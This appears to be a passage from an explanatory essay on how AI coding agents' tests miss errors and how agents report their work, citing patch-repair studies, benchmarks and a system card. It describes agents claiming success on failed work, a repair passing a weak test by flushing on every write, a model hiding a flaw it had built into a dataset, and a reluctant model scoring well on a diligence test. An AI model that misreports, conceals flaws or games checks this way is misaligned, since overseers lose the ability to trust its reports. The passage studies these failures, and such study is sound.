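Myers warned that programmers who misread a specification carry the misreading into their own tests, and this applies to agents too. More tests from the same author can reveal errors in carrying out the plan, but not an error in the plan itself.

Incorrect patches often stem from a misunderstanding of the task or the existing code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied 400 attempts by four open models at difficult software repairs. They split the models' reasoning into individual claims about the task or the code and checked each one against the evidence. Of 188 incorrect patches, 127 traced back to a false claim. One such claim was that a program already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. A test that used one or two fields would have passed and seemed to confirm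 the claim.

To test whether the false claims mattered, the researchers corrected a claim just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the defect linked to that claim 89% of the time, but only about 12% of the tasks passed as a result, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the fixed one. Counting false claims wouldn't identify bad patches, since 96.7% of successful attempts also contained at least one. The models were wrong more often about how the existing code worked (13.5% of claims) than about what the task required (5.5%).

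FeatureArc shows that an agent's checks can miss errors even when they cover every acceptance criterion. With full coverage, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some criteria. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the checks covered every criterion and passed, and no mistake remained from the previous stage. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused just over half of these failures. In a sample of 60, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was written in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12 and followed from the original code in 14, so the agents had the information they needed to write the right test.

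Tests can also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta asked four models to write tests from a specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. Depending on the model, the code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites. Some of the other suites may have allowed only one reading of a specification that permits several, but an agent that relied on them would still change working code.

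Even a test the model didn't write can pass for the wrong reason. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined a repair to Django, a web framework. The task was to make an explicit "flush" command send waiting output immediately. One model left that command ineffective and instead made every write operation flush. The repair passed the official test, which wrote some text, called flush and then checked only that a flush had occurred at some point. When Gao cleared the record of flushes between the write and the command, the repair failed. It also caused an error with output objects that support writing but not flushing.

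### Reporting flaws without being asked

An agent that can't repair a flaw can still tell the user about it. In a sample of 600 requests from earlier runs of BOBA-Bench, the agents claimed success in 79% of the submissions that failed and 70% of those that passed. Most of the difference came from Fable 5, but a claim of success wasn't good evidence that the work was right for any of the five models. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

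AI companies now test models for honest reporting before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a planted-error test. The model gets a dataset and a small program to analyse it with. Either the data contain a flaw, such as missing values, or the program mishandles them, for instance by recording a broken measurement as zero. Nobody asks the model to look for problems. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 each raised the issue in every case.

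Yet in the BOBA review, Opus 5 accepted 89% of wrong implementations and Opus 4.8 accepted 95%, even though the task was to judge them. The most likely reason is that the errors were of different kinds. Anthropic describes its planted flaws as obvious, while the BOBA errors were natural ones that their authors' checks had missed. Anthropic's test also had no clean controls.

A second test in the card measures diligence. The model must find out why a computing job is failing, and a careless investigation would lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem. But the right response is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that is reluctant to act scores well even if it investigates very little. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 beat the newer Mythos 5 for this reason. The test would need to include some faulty machines to distinguish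 careful models from hesitant ones.

Anthropic also has a model run about 3,200 simulated investigations of each new model and score what it finds. The scores cover important omissions, failure to disclose careless work, and claims that a task is complete or verified when it isn't. Overall, Opus 5 did better in this audit than Anthropic's earlier models. The card reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

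Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a less favourable account of earlier models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 extensively on difficult research tasks. He writes that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He says they do this mostly on large or unusual tasks and on work that a program can't easily check.

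*The Safety Tests Are Breaking* (2026), an article about AI safety testing, describes one of Greenblatt's examples, in which he asked a model to build a dataset of questions that could only be answered by combining several sources. The model put the answer to each question into the question itself, which made the dataset useless. When he asked for samples, it showed him well-formatted ones without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it named the flaw at once.

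The article concludes that the model had seen the problem all along, but the question may instead have prompted a check that the model hadn't made before. Anthropic's card contains some evidence for the first explanation. Its researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and in some transcripts where Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions identified them as fabrications. These transcripts came from an earlier version of the model, mostly from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, and the translations may be inaccurate.

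Greenblatt's question also implies that something may be wrong, so a model might have named a problem in a sound dataset too. Asking takes little effort and can reveal a flaw that is obvious once the model looks for it. It is a much weaker safeguard against ordinary coding mistakes, since the lenient reviewers in BOBA-Bench were explicitly asked to judge each implementation and still accepted at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.
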